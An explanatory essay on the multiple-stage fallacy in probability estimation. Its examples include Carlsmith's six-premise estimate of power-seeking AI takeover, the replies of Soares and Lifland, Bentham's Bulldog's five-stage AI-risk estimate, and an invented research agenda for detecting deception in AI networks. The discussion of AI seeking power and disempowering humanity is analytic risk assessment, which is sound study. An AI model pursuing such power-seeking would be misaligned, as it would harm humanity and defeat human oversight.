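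*Multiple stages of fallacy* also looks at the probabilities that reviewers gave for each stage of Carlsmith's report on the risk of AI takeover. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who thought one stage likely tended to think the others likely too. One would expect this if reviewers' general outlooks drive their separate answers. For instance, a belief that AI abilities will jump suddenly makes alignment look harder and a takeover look easier. The post advises putting almost no trust in the result, partly because the 15 correlations are not independent. The result also concerns differences between reviewers, so it doesn't show whether any single reviewer conditioned badly.

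### The logical-induction argument

The post's formal argument is about an idealized reasoner. *Logical Induction* (2016) develops a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities act as market prices. Each day, traders can buy or sell shares in a statement, and a share is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

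A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner who sets the prices is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit the market, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose a fast program lists a new provable statement each day, and finding the proofs takes much longer than listing the statements. The inductor's probability for the statement listed on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait until the proof appeared, collect at least five cents' profit and start again. By repeating this forever, the trader would earn unlimited money from an initial dollar, which the definition rules out.

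A logical inductor also remains one when it takes on a new assumption, provided that it now counts the assumption among its axioms. *Multiple stages of fallacy* combines the two results. Let a fast program list statements ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, all consistent with the axioms but perhaps impossible to prove from them. If the reasoner assumes the statements, each becomes trivially provable, so the result about provable statements applies:

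Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Pₙ is the reasoner's probability on day n. Given that the program has been right about n statements, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that it will be right about the next, even if none of the statements follows from the others and each looked unlikely on its own. The reasoner doesn't need to know why the program is right.

The result holds in the limit and sets no bound on how quickly the probabilities must converge. The estimator in the previous section who thought every value of p equally likely has the same property, but gives the next component a 99% chance only after 98 successes. Another reasoner could assign 10% to each of the first thousand statements and still satisfy the theorem. Silver's list had only six entries, too few for the theorem to constrain their probabilities. The requirement that a fast program generate the statements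 also rules out no list this short, because a program can store and print it.

The theorem also describes how an ideal reasoner learns, so it can't show that human estimators learn too slowly. At most, it undermines one excuse for not updating, which is that the later stages have no logical connection to the earlier ones. An unbroken run of successes from one source is evidence about that source, even if the successes have nothing else in common.

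### Kaufman's defence

In a blog reply titled *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) denied that his estimate had the faults Yudkowsky described. He had written in a footnote that every probability was conditional on none of the earlier failures having happened. His figure for the cryonics organization going out of business, for example, covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed first. He had also tried to think through what earlier successes would imply. He thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would prove too expensive, because a world able to do it would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers.

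Kaufman left out alternative routes because he saw only one likely path, in which scientists scan the frozen brain and run it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving the body below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are toxic. He accepted part of the complaint about middling numbers. His first version had so many categories of "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason, and a later version corrected this. He rejected the suggestion that he had wanted a low answer. He had hoped cryonics would work, and before building the model he had decided the probability at which he would sign up.

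He largely agreed with Yudkowsky about imagined successes. He called it "really hard" to imagine having watched the earlier stages succeed, and thought this a reason to take multiple-stage predictions less seriously. He still preferred them to guessing directly at a large and uncertain outcome, because a direct guess has little to go on and because listing the steps counteracts the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take and how much can go wrong.

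Kaufman's example of the method working is the conversion funnel, the series of steps by which visitors to a website become customers. Businesses estimate the share of people who complete each step and multiply the shares. He reports, without giving figures, that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. This is a favorable case for the method, because a business can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Each rate is already conditional on success at the earlier steps, so nobody has to imagine that success. Researchers have no such counts for an agenda that nobody has completed.

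Others accept most of Yudkowsky's warnings but object to the name. Some describe a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is true for any number of stages, and errors come from the numbers people put into it or from treating optional stages as required. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the label lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages, without identifying an error in it. They thought this had happened to Kaufman.

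### Whether the method is doomed

Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should try the approach, since even Silver couldn't make it work, because "It's a doomed methodology." His evidence is thin, consisting of two examples he chose himself. Nobody can yet check the cryonics estimate against an outcome, which leaves one election. *Multiple stages of fallacy* agrees with him on the main point, with 75% confidence in its claims, including that the approach gives systematically low answers. But it reports finding no good evidence for the common assertion that experience has shown this.

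Estimating the overall probability directly, without stages, wouldn't remove the difficulty either. A correct direct estimate equals the product of the correct conditional probabilities, so a person who misjudges how the stages depend on each other is likely to misjudge the overall probability too. Silver's stages at least let critics locate his error, because in March 2016 they could compare 25% with 75% and see which belief had failed. If he had published only the 2%, they would have known that he was surprised, but not which of his beliefs about the race were wrong.

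Yudkowsky uses the chain rule when he splits the market's 74% into stage probabilities of 90% and 80%. He starts from the overall probability and works out what it requires of each stage, and the same method applies to research agendas. Someone who thinks a five-component agenda has an even chance of success must also believe that the conditional probabilities average about 87%. If that seems too high for the soundness test, even given that the definition and the evidence have succeeded, then 50% is too high as well. His argument gives good reason to distrust a product of middling numbers when the later ones don't reflect the earlier successes, but it doesn't show that people can never take those successes into account properly.

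### Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate

The charge came up again after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower humanity at 2.6%. He considered five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones failing.

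| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, given that the earlier ones failed | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses alarm people into shutting the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

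Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had not committed it, because he had conditioned explicitly. He thought the Trump case was different because a candidate who passes three stages is very likely to pass the rest, whereas the last safeguard might still hold even if the first four fail.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been associated with Yudkowsky, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He agrees that reasoning in stages can be sound, but argues that someone can say a probability is conditional without actually applying the condition. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about better alignment methods include rewarding an AI for good behaviour in many environments. But by that stage the estimate already assumes that this kind of training has failed, so the same evidence raises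 two probabilities when it should count only once.

Harms at first took "ordinary training" to mean only training on human feedback. After a commenter objected, he accepted that it meant current alignment methods in general. This broader meaning addresses some of his criticisms of that stage, but it strengthens the charge of double counting because it leaves fewer methods for the next stage.

Harms also objects to Bentham's Bulldog's remark that an "outside view" of each step, a judgement from general experience without looking into the details, leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms imagines someone who knows nothing particular about the year 2093 and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving it, then does the same for each of 100 years. Together these estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction, though the person never pictured what would happen in any of those years. Harms adds that the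 five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

How much the double counting matters depends on how far the later probabilities should fall. Suppose the failure of ordinary training shows that alignment is harder than it looked, lowering the chance of finding better methods in time from 70% to 40%. The chance of catastrophe then doubles to 5.2%. If a run of failures also lowers the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, and the chance that the AI is too weak from 20% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 8.7%, more than three times the original estimate but still far below the near-certainty claimed in the work Bentham's Bulldog was reviewing.

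Harms thinks anyone who gives a chance below 5%, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. He does not claim that correcting the stages would produce near-certainty. On the same assumption, Bentham's Bulldog's original figures imply 2.9% and the adjusted figures imply 9.7%. The fallacy could therefore explain why Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is below 5%, but most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is.

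Harms does the same. He disputes the 60% estimate for a shutdown after near-misses by listing five things that would have to go right: the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. But people who had noticed the danger, united and won would be much more likely than usual to agree on a ban, so the 80% figures also need to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

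He would replace the five stages with two questions, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether things will turn out well if they do. For example, he suggests merging ordinary training with the better methods, which at Bentham's Bulldog's figures would give a 91% chance that one or the other works. Merging the stages doesn't change the product, because 30% of 30% is still a 9% chance of failure. It changes the estimate only if the estimator finds 91% harder to believe than two successive 70% chances.

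## How the choice of stages moves the estimate

Splitting or merging stages shouldn't change the product. If an estimator divides a component with a 50% chance of success into two equally hard steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 71%. In long lists, people usually raise their figures too little as the steps get smaller, which makes the product too low.

### The number of stages

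An estimator who knows little about a subject and wants to sound reasonable may give every stage about 50%. Multiplying the stages then gives 12.5% for three, 1.6% for six and 0.1% for ten. The estimate falls as the list grows, even though the estimator has learned nothing new about the outcome.

A long enough list of stages can make the estimate too low even when each stage gets a high probability. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance and someone divides it into 24 parts. If each part gets 95%, the product is 29%. For the product to be 90%, each part would need about 99.6%. The first part could keep its 95%, but the other 23 would then need about 99.8% each, given that the earlier ones had succeeded.

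Moving each probability even slightly towards 50% greatly distorts the final estimate when there are many stages. In the table below, the outcome again has a 90% chance and the stages have equal conditional probabilities, but the estimator moves each correct probability a tenth of the way towards 50%.

| Number of parts | Correct figure for each part | Estimator's figure for each part | Estimator's product |
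|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 91.9% | 78% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 93.4% | 67% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 49% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 94.6% | 26% |

Each of the estimator's figures for a single part is within five percentage points of the correct one, so a critic who checked them one at a time might not object to any. The same pull makes very unlikely outcomes look likelier than they are. If the correct figure for each of five stages were 10%, the estimator would give each 14%, and the product would be about five times too high.

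### Why answers drift towards the middle

Part of the pull towards 50% seems to come from how the question is worded. In 2003, the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich reported that people's probabilities depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. People who know nothing about the weather tend to start by giving each possibility an equal probability, known as the ignorance prior. They tend to start at 50% if asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, because they consider two possibilities, yes and no, but at 14% if asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, because they consider all seven days.

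*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 American participants. About half answered questions worded to suggest two possibilities, and the rest answered the same questions worded to suggest more than two.

| Event | Equal share under the second wording | Median answer, two possibilities suggested | Median answer, more suggested |
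|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises more than any other in the Dow Jones index | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| A weather outcome covering five of seven possibilities | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| A job candidate receives an offer | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The difference was too small to rule out chance for the IBM question, and for the lacrosse question, whether chance could be ruled out depended on the statistical test. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. In a further experiment, participants chose between a safe payment and a bet. The wording of the bet made no clear difference, though in 2003 it had raised the share who took the bet from 11% to 23%. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. They decided how to count the first experiment's three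 questions toward that verdict after seeing the results.

The job question is the closest to estimating a research agenda because participants had some relevant evidence, an excerpt from a recommendation letter. The wording still moved the median by 20 points. Someone who breaks an agenda into stages answers a series of yes-or-no questions, a form that pulls answers towards 50%. But none of these experiments had people multiply conditional probabilities, so they don't show how far a six-stage estimate would drift.

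*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people started from equal probabilities for the listed events and then adjusted too little. The bias weakened as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The bias may therefore be strong in estimates for research agendas, which have no track record. Giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't help much, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence on which events were listed when people stated a lower and an upper probability.

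*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a model of why knowledge matters, in which people judge a probability by bringing a few cases to mind and combining them with a starting assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. If that assumption counts as one success and one failure, someone who imagines four attempts at a stage, all successful, has five successes out of six and answers 83%. To reach the 99.6% that the 24-part list requires, they would have to imagine more than 220 successes in a row.

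### Lists of ways to fail

A list also changes an estimate by calling particular possibilities to mind. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more likely when its description spells out ways it could happen, and less likely when the description of the alternative spells out ways the alternative could happen. For example, they judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

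One possible explanation is that people take the researcher's wording as a hint. To test this, the experimenters asked participants to estimate the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. The digit was clearly arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

An agenda can fail at any required component, so listing the components also lists ways it could fail. Doing so should lower the estimate, and sometimes the lower estimate will be better. Physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to neglect diagnoses and outcomes that the question didn't name, and a proponent who has never listed the obstacles to a plan may neglect them in the same way. Kaufman relied on this point to defend his long list of things that could go wrong with cryonics.

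Support theory also has exceptions. It implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. An estimator therefore can't apply a standard correction for a list's length.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed argument about whether a list of stages determined an estimate concerns AI takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He means, roughly, a catastrophe that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how power over people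 would help with those plans. Each of his six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises.

Nate Soares gave his own figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
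| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
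| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in the report. He warned that he might have failed to update on the earlier premises, and that a longer list of premises might lower the result. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false, so he called the product a lower bound and said he would raise it by a percentage point or two. On the other hand, he pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true. When he used low and high probabilities for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

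Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive dangerous ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause a catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he had worked with the six-premise version first and tried to make his figures consistent.

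### Soares's objection

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. He gave the premises of the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He argued that "reasonable uncertainty" about each step pushes a six-step estimate towards 1.6% and a three-step estimate towards 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%, and Soares worried that the fallacy had mostly determined the result.

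Closeness to 4.4% is weak evidence, since many honest estimates would fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. Carlsmith's six figures also ranged from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%, so he wasn't simply answering 50% each time. Soares's own estimates are better evidence. Before working out his six-premise product, he guessed that it would be lower than 77%, and it came to 69%. In the short version he had given 95% to dangerous systems causing a catastrophe, but the three corresponding premises in the long version multiply to 90%. He took the drop to mean that he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy either. Rounding may be enough to explain it, though, because he chose figures to the nearest 5%, which left no option between 95% and 100%.

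The difference between 5% and 77% is far too large to come from the number of stages. On the three-premise version, Soares's figures are higher by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75, and he says that he and Carlsmith disagree substantially about AI. For example, Soares doubts that many failures would be bad enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet mild enough to leave humanity in charge, and he expects society to waste any warning it gets. As evidence he cites the response to the coronavirus, which he calls a 10 trillion dollar warning about pandemics. Carlsmith replies that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, provoked strong reactions.

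Soares's more general complaint is about which side of the question gets the long list. Carlsmith had also written the argument in terms of things going well, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In that version, humanity is safe if any one premise holds: the systems don't become feasible, or safe ones aren't much harder to build, or the dangerous ones don't cause a catastrophe. If each premise gets a reasonable-sounding 50%, the total chance of safety is 87.5% with three premises and 98.4% with six, so the 95% did not reassure Soares.

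Soares proposed comparing the case for catastrophe with a case for survival that is also a conjunction. To survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that whichever outcome the estimator writes as a conjunction will look unlikely.

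Accepting both estimates, 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, leaves more than 70% of futures unaccounted for. The same problem arises with the invented agenda for detecting deception, which has a 7.8% chance of success if its five components are independent. But developers will lack the check only if every approach to some component fails, nobody outside the project solves it, and they go ahead without waiting. At 60% each, these conditions multiply to 21.6%. The two figures add up to only 29%, so an estimator who finds both lists plausible has underrated some of the conditions or treated optional ones as required.

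### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. An estimator should break this into parts and multiply their almost independent probabilities, and the tiny result would not be a fallacy. He therefore rejected any general rule against long lists of stages. An estimator has to judge how many separate things a claim requires and list that many.

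He added that a good breakdown treats a shared cause as a separate premise. If Trump's chances in 2016 depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask how likely that was, then add the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. For the forecaster imagined earlier, 5.3 of the 6 percentage points come from futures in which Trump is a strong candidate. The forecaster no longer has to imagine how each success would change the next estimate, because the stages are independent within each case.

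Carlsmith also considered which shared causes his argument had left out, and named fast or concentrated growth in AI abilities, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". He thought the difficulty of alignment had little real connection with when the systems arrive or how well society responds. On this view, the correlation among his premises lies mostly in the estimator's beliefs. But he accepted that trillion-dollar damage and the complete loss of human power might be more closely linked than his figures implied, and was considering changing the fifth premise's probability. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the product to 10%.

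He answered the charge that he had missed alternative routes by arguing that almost any story of AI takeover includes most of his premises, since the systems must exist, there must be great damage and humanity must lose power. The main exceptions he could think of were systems that somebody builds or deploys without strong incentives, and an easy alignment problem that people get wrong anyway. He didn't think such cases made up anything close to half the risk. Even if they did make up half, his 5% estimate would rise only to 10%.

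He raised a similar objection to the survival argument, whose conditions are not all necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem were easy. If survival were certain when all three conditions held and 30% likely otherwise, its overall probability would be 46%, about twice Soares's figure.

Carlsmith said he disagreed overall with Soares because he gave some weight to many hopeful possibilities, including an easier problem, slower progress and better institutions. He therefore put a significant chance on "no" for premises where Soares was above 90%, and said that "this adds up". It should add up if the possibilities are separate, but if they all come from one general optimism, he should expect them to fail together, and the product of his probabilities is too low.

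In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The change fits Soares's complaint that 5% was too low, but it doesn't show that the list of premises caused the low estimate. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also named the multiple-stage fallacy as a likely source of disagreement, but their more basic reason for commenting was a worry that people in the effective altruism movement had long understated AI risk in public.

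Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, objected to its goal as well as its list. Players of strategy board games look for positions from which they are likely to win, and he thought people should similarly ask how humanity could reach a state in which a takeover is very unlikely. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. Readers can then easily forget how many developers would all have to avoid causing this. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all ten would is 35%.

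Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, so he reached a much higher estimate of the risk using the same breakdown he criticized. Carlsmith replied that asking about a good future in general would bring in misuse of AI, other kinds of disaster and much else outside the report. Lifland granted part of this, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone estimating whether a research agenda will succeed faces the same choice, and can ask whether five components succeed or whether every major developer ends up using the result.

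### Long lists of sufficient routes

The mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many routes to an outcome, any one of which would be enough, and to give each a little too much. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose someone lists 50 far-fetched ways for a plan to succeed and, reluctant to go lower, gives each a 2% chance. If the routes are independent, this implies a 64% chance that at least one works. If each route deserves only 0.1%, the correct figure is about 5%. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes a doubtful outcome look probable here, just as it makes long conjunctions look too unlikely.

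Adding the probabilities is even worse, because the sum is correct only if no two routes can both work. Suppose researchers have five methods for finding evidence of deception inside a network, each with a 30% chance of working. The sum is 150%, which is impossible, and the formula for independent methods gives 83%. Now suppose each method has a 54% chance if networks are explainable and a 6% chance if they aren't, the two cases are equally likely, and the methods are otherwise independent. Each method still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 62%, because the methods tend to fail together.

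People seldom write out such a calculation. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that the outcome could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to assume that the total probability is high. A critic can't check unstated probabilities. With a written list, the critic could at least ask whether two routes are the same one in different words.

### Checking a listed stage

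An estimator can test each stage before giving it a number, beginning with whether it is required. The cost component of the invented agenda seems required, but developers might use a working check even if it is too expensive. If there is a 30% chance that they would, the factor for cost rises from 60% to 72%, and the agenda's independence product rises from 7.8% to 9.3%.

A stage should also be distinct from the others. Suppose the estimator adds a sixth component, that people can interpret the signs of deception, and also gives it 60%, which lowers the product to 4.7%. Researchers could hardly have shown that the signs track deception without being able to interpret them, so if the soundness test succeeds, the sixth component should get nearly 100%. Estimators can often catch this mistake by splitting a component and checking whether the product stays the same.

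Finally, there may be another route to the payoff. Researchers might skip the exact definition of deception, collect thousands of examples and train a detector on them. If this has a 10% chance of working when the main plan fails, the chance of getting a usable check rises from 7.8% to 17%. Alternative routes matter most when the product of the stage probabilities is small, because even an unpromising one can then be more likely to work than the main plan. But they don't make the agenda itself more valuable. If the detector would have had the same 10% chance without the agenda, the agenda adds seven percentage points, slightly less than the 7.8 it would add if there were no other way to get a check.

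## When multiplying gives too high a figure

The product of the component probabilities can also be too high. The invented agenda's chance of success could be below 7.8% because success in one component may make another harder, the five solutions may not work together, the list may be incomplete, or some components may have less than a 60% chance.

### Components that compete

If the definition and the evidence each have a 60% chance of succeeding, multiplying gives a 36% chance that both succeed. But if the evidence has only a 40% chance when the definition succeeds, the chance of both is 24%. For the evidence to have a 60% chance overall, it must then have a 90% chance when the definition fails.

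| Outcome | Out of 100 futures, if the components are independent | If they compete |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 36 | 24 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 48 | 72 |
| Neither succeeds | 16 | 4 |

Researchers solve 1.2 components on average with or without competition. Competition makes it less likely that both components will fail, which would suit a funder who valued each component separately, but a conjunctive agenda succeeds only when both components do.

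When components share a fixed budget, funding one can leave less for the others. Suppose a team can afford to work properly on only three of the five components in the invented agenda, and nobody knows yet which three it will choose. A component has a 90% chance of success if the team funds it properly and 15% if not, which averages to 60%. Whichever three the team chooses, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9³ × 0.15², or 1.6%, about a fifth of the 7.8% that comes from multiplying the five averages. The error would be larger if an estimator asked five specialists about their own components and each assumed proper funding, because five answers of 90% multiply to 59%.

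Components compete when success in one uses up something that another needs. Sharing a budget doesn't always make them compete. A component that succeeds early and cheaply leaves more money for the rest, and when the total budget is uncertain, its size is a shared cause that raises or lowers every component's chances together.

A design choice can also make one component more likely to succeed and another less likely. In the invented agenda, a detector that is itself a large neural network might work best on the largest models, but it would be hard to show what its output measures. A simple formula would be easier to test but more likely to miss signs of deception in a large model. Suppose the formula gives soundness a 90% chance and scaling 30%, the neural network reverses these figures, and the team is equally likely to choose either. Each component then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying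 these gives 36%, but the chance that both succeed is 27% with either design. When explainable networks raised both components from 30% to 90%, the chance for any pair was 45%.

The team might find a compromise between the two designs. If a middle design gave each component a 70% chance, the chance that both succeed would be 49%. If it gave each 45%, the chance would be 20%, lower than with either original design. The estimator therefore needs to know how much soundness the team would lose for a given gain in scaling.

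### Solutions that don't fit together

Researchers may be able to solve each component separately but not all of them in one system. Suppose a team has ten candidate designs and three components to solve.

| Designs | Component one | Component two | Component three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Works | Fails | Works |
| 5 and 6 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 7 to 10 | Fails | Works | Works |

The three components work in six, six and eight of the ten designs. Every pair works together in at least two designs, but no design has all three working. If the team picks a design at random, multiplying the components' separate chances of 60%, 60% and 80% gives a 28.8% chance of success, when the actual chance is zero. The chain rule gives zero because component two works in only two of the six designs in which component one works, and component three works in neither of those two.

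Funders could easily misread progress on this agenda. Three groups using different designs could each correctly announce a solution to their component, and any two components could appear together in a working demonstration. The agenda would still be certain to fail with these designs.

The confusion comes from two meanings of "solved". If a component counts as solved when it works in some design, all three are certain to be solvable, and multiplying their probabilities gives 100%. But the agenda succeeds only if all three work in the same design, so each conditional probability must be the chance that a component works in the design that solved the earlier ones. In the invented agenda, an exact definition of deception might apply only to networks that researchers built to be easy to analyse, while the cheap method might work only on the networks that developers already use.

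The team could look for more designs, but how much this helps depends on why the solutions conflict. If each design had an independent 28.8% chance of combining all three components, ten designs would give a 97% chance that at least one did. If a general trade-off prevents the solutions from working together, the next ten designs will probably fail for the same reason as the first ten.

### Components missing from the list

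Lists of components tend to cover the problems researchers already recognize as research. The invented agenda leaves out integration, the work of combining the five results into one working check. Researchers might test soundness on an early version and then change the method to make it scale, so the test may not apply to the final version. The agenda also leaves out adoption. A sound check that needs few resources is no use if developers decline to run it because it might delay a release. Other problems will be ones nobody has thought of.

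The estimator can correct for these omissions with one more conditional factor:

P(payoff) = P(all listed components succeed) × P(nothing else prevents the payoff, given that they all succeed)

Suppose integration has an 80% chance once the five components have succeeded, adoption has a 70% chance if integration also succeeds, and there is an 80% chance after both that no unforeseen problem stops the agenda. Multiplying these gives an extra factor of 45%, which lowers the independence product from 7.8% to 3.5%, and the 29.6% from the example with explainable networks to 13%.

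The listed components can't supply the remaining factor, which is the probability that the project succeeds if they all do. Their five probabilities would be the same whether the list came from a team that had built a prototype or from someone who wrote it in an afternoon, but the second list is much more likely to be incomplete. The estimator needs other evidence, such as how often similar projects failed after all their planned parts worked. The estimator also shouldn't simply use the failure rate for all projects, because a team that has solved five hard problems is probably better than average at combining them.

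Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argue in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people judge the risk of an expedition by imagining difficulties it couldn't cope with. They may greatly underestimate the risk if some dangers are hard to conceive or don't come to mind. They may also overestimate it, because vivid descriptions of many difficulties can make an expedition seem more dangerous than it is. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate, for example, allowed too much for unlisted failures.

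### Inflated probabilities for single components

Small errors in the component probabilities produce a large error in the product if they are all in the same direction. If each of the invented agenda's five components really has a 50% chance, the independence product is 3.1%, but estimates of 60% would give 7.8%, about 2.5 times as high. The estimates will most likely come from the person proposing the agenda, who may be optimistic about all five components.

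People can be too optimistic about their own plans, a tendency that Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported on 37 students who had estimated how long they would take to finish their theses. The average estimate was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

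In a study published the next year, the same psychologists asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing their academic projects. Only 13% had finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. If five independent components each had a 99% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five would be ready would be 95%. If each had a 45% chance, like the students' projects, it would be 1.8%.

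These studies concern lateness, which matters for an alignment agenda if it has to succeed before developers build dangerous systems. Professional researchers may predict better than students, so the 45% may not hold for them. The planning fallacy affects people's predictions about their own tasks, whereas outside observers tend to overestimate how long tasks will take. In one experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias, so some of the optimism may come from wanting to impress others, a motive that is likely to be strong in a grant application.

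Estimates are also too high when "solved" comes to mean solving an easier problem. The definition component requires an exact statement of what deception is. Over several years, researchers might settle for a statement about false answers on a particular set of test questions, because they can make progress on that. If an estimator gives the easier version of each component a 60% chance, and each solution has an independent 80% chance of also solving the original problem, each original component has a 48% chance. The product for five components falls from 7.8% to 2.5%.

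Drift in one component also affects the others. An estimator may judge the soundness test assuming it starts from an exact definition of deception. If researchers have only a definition of false answers, they might prove that the check detects those and still not know whether it detects other kinds of deception.

### Experiments on chains of events

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had participants choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices fitted the hypothesis that people judge the probability of a series to be too close to the probability of each event in it. Participants therefore overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

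Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with marbles that shows both errors.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing it each time | 52% |

Most participants preferred the seven draws in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the seven tries, so they chose the less likely bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They add that this leads to unwarranted optimism about plans that succeed only if every event in a series occurs, such as developing a new product. Because the probabilities differ by only two percentage points, the bets are a good test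 of the direction of the error but not of its size.

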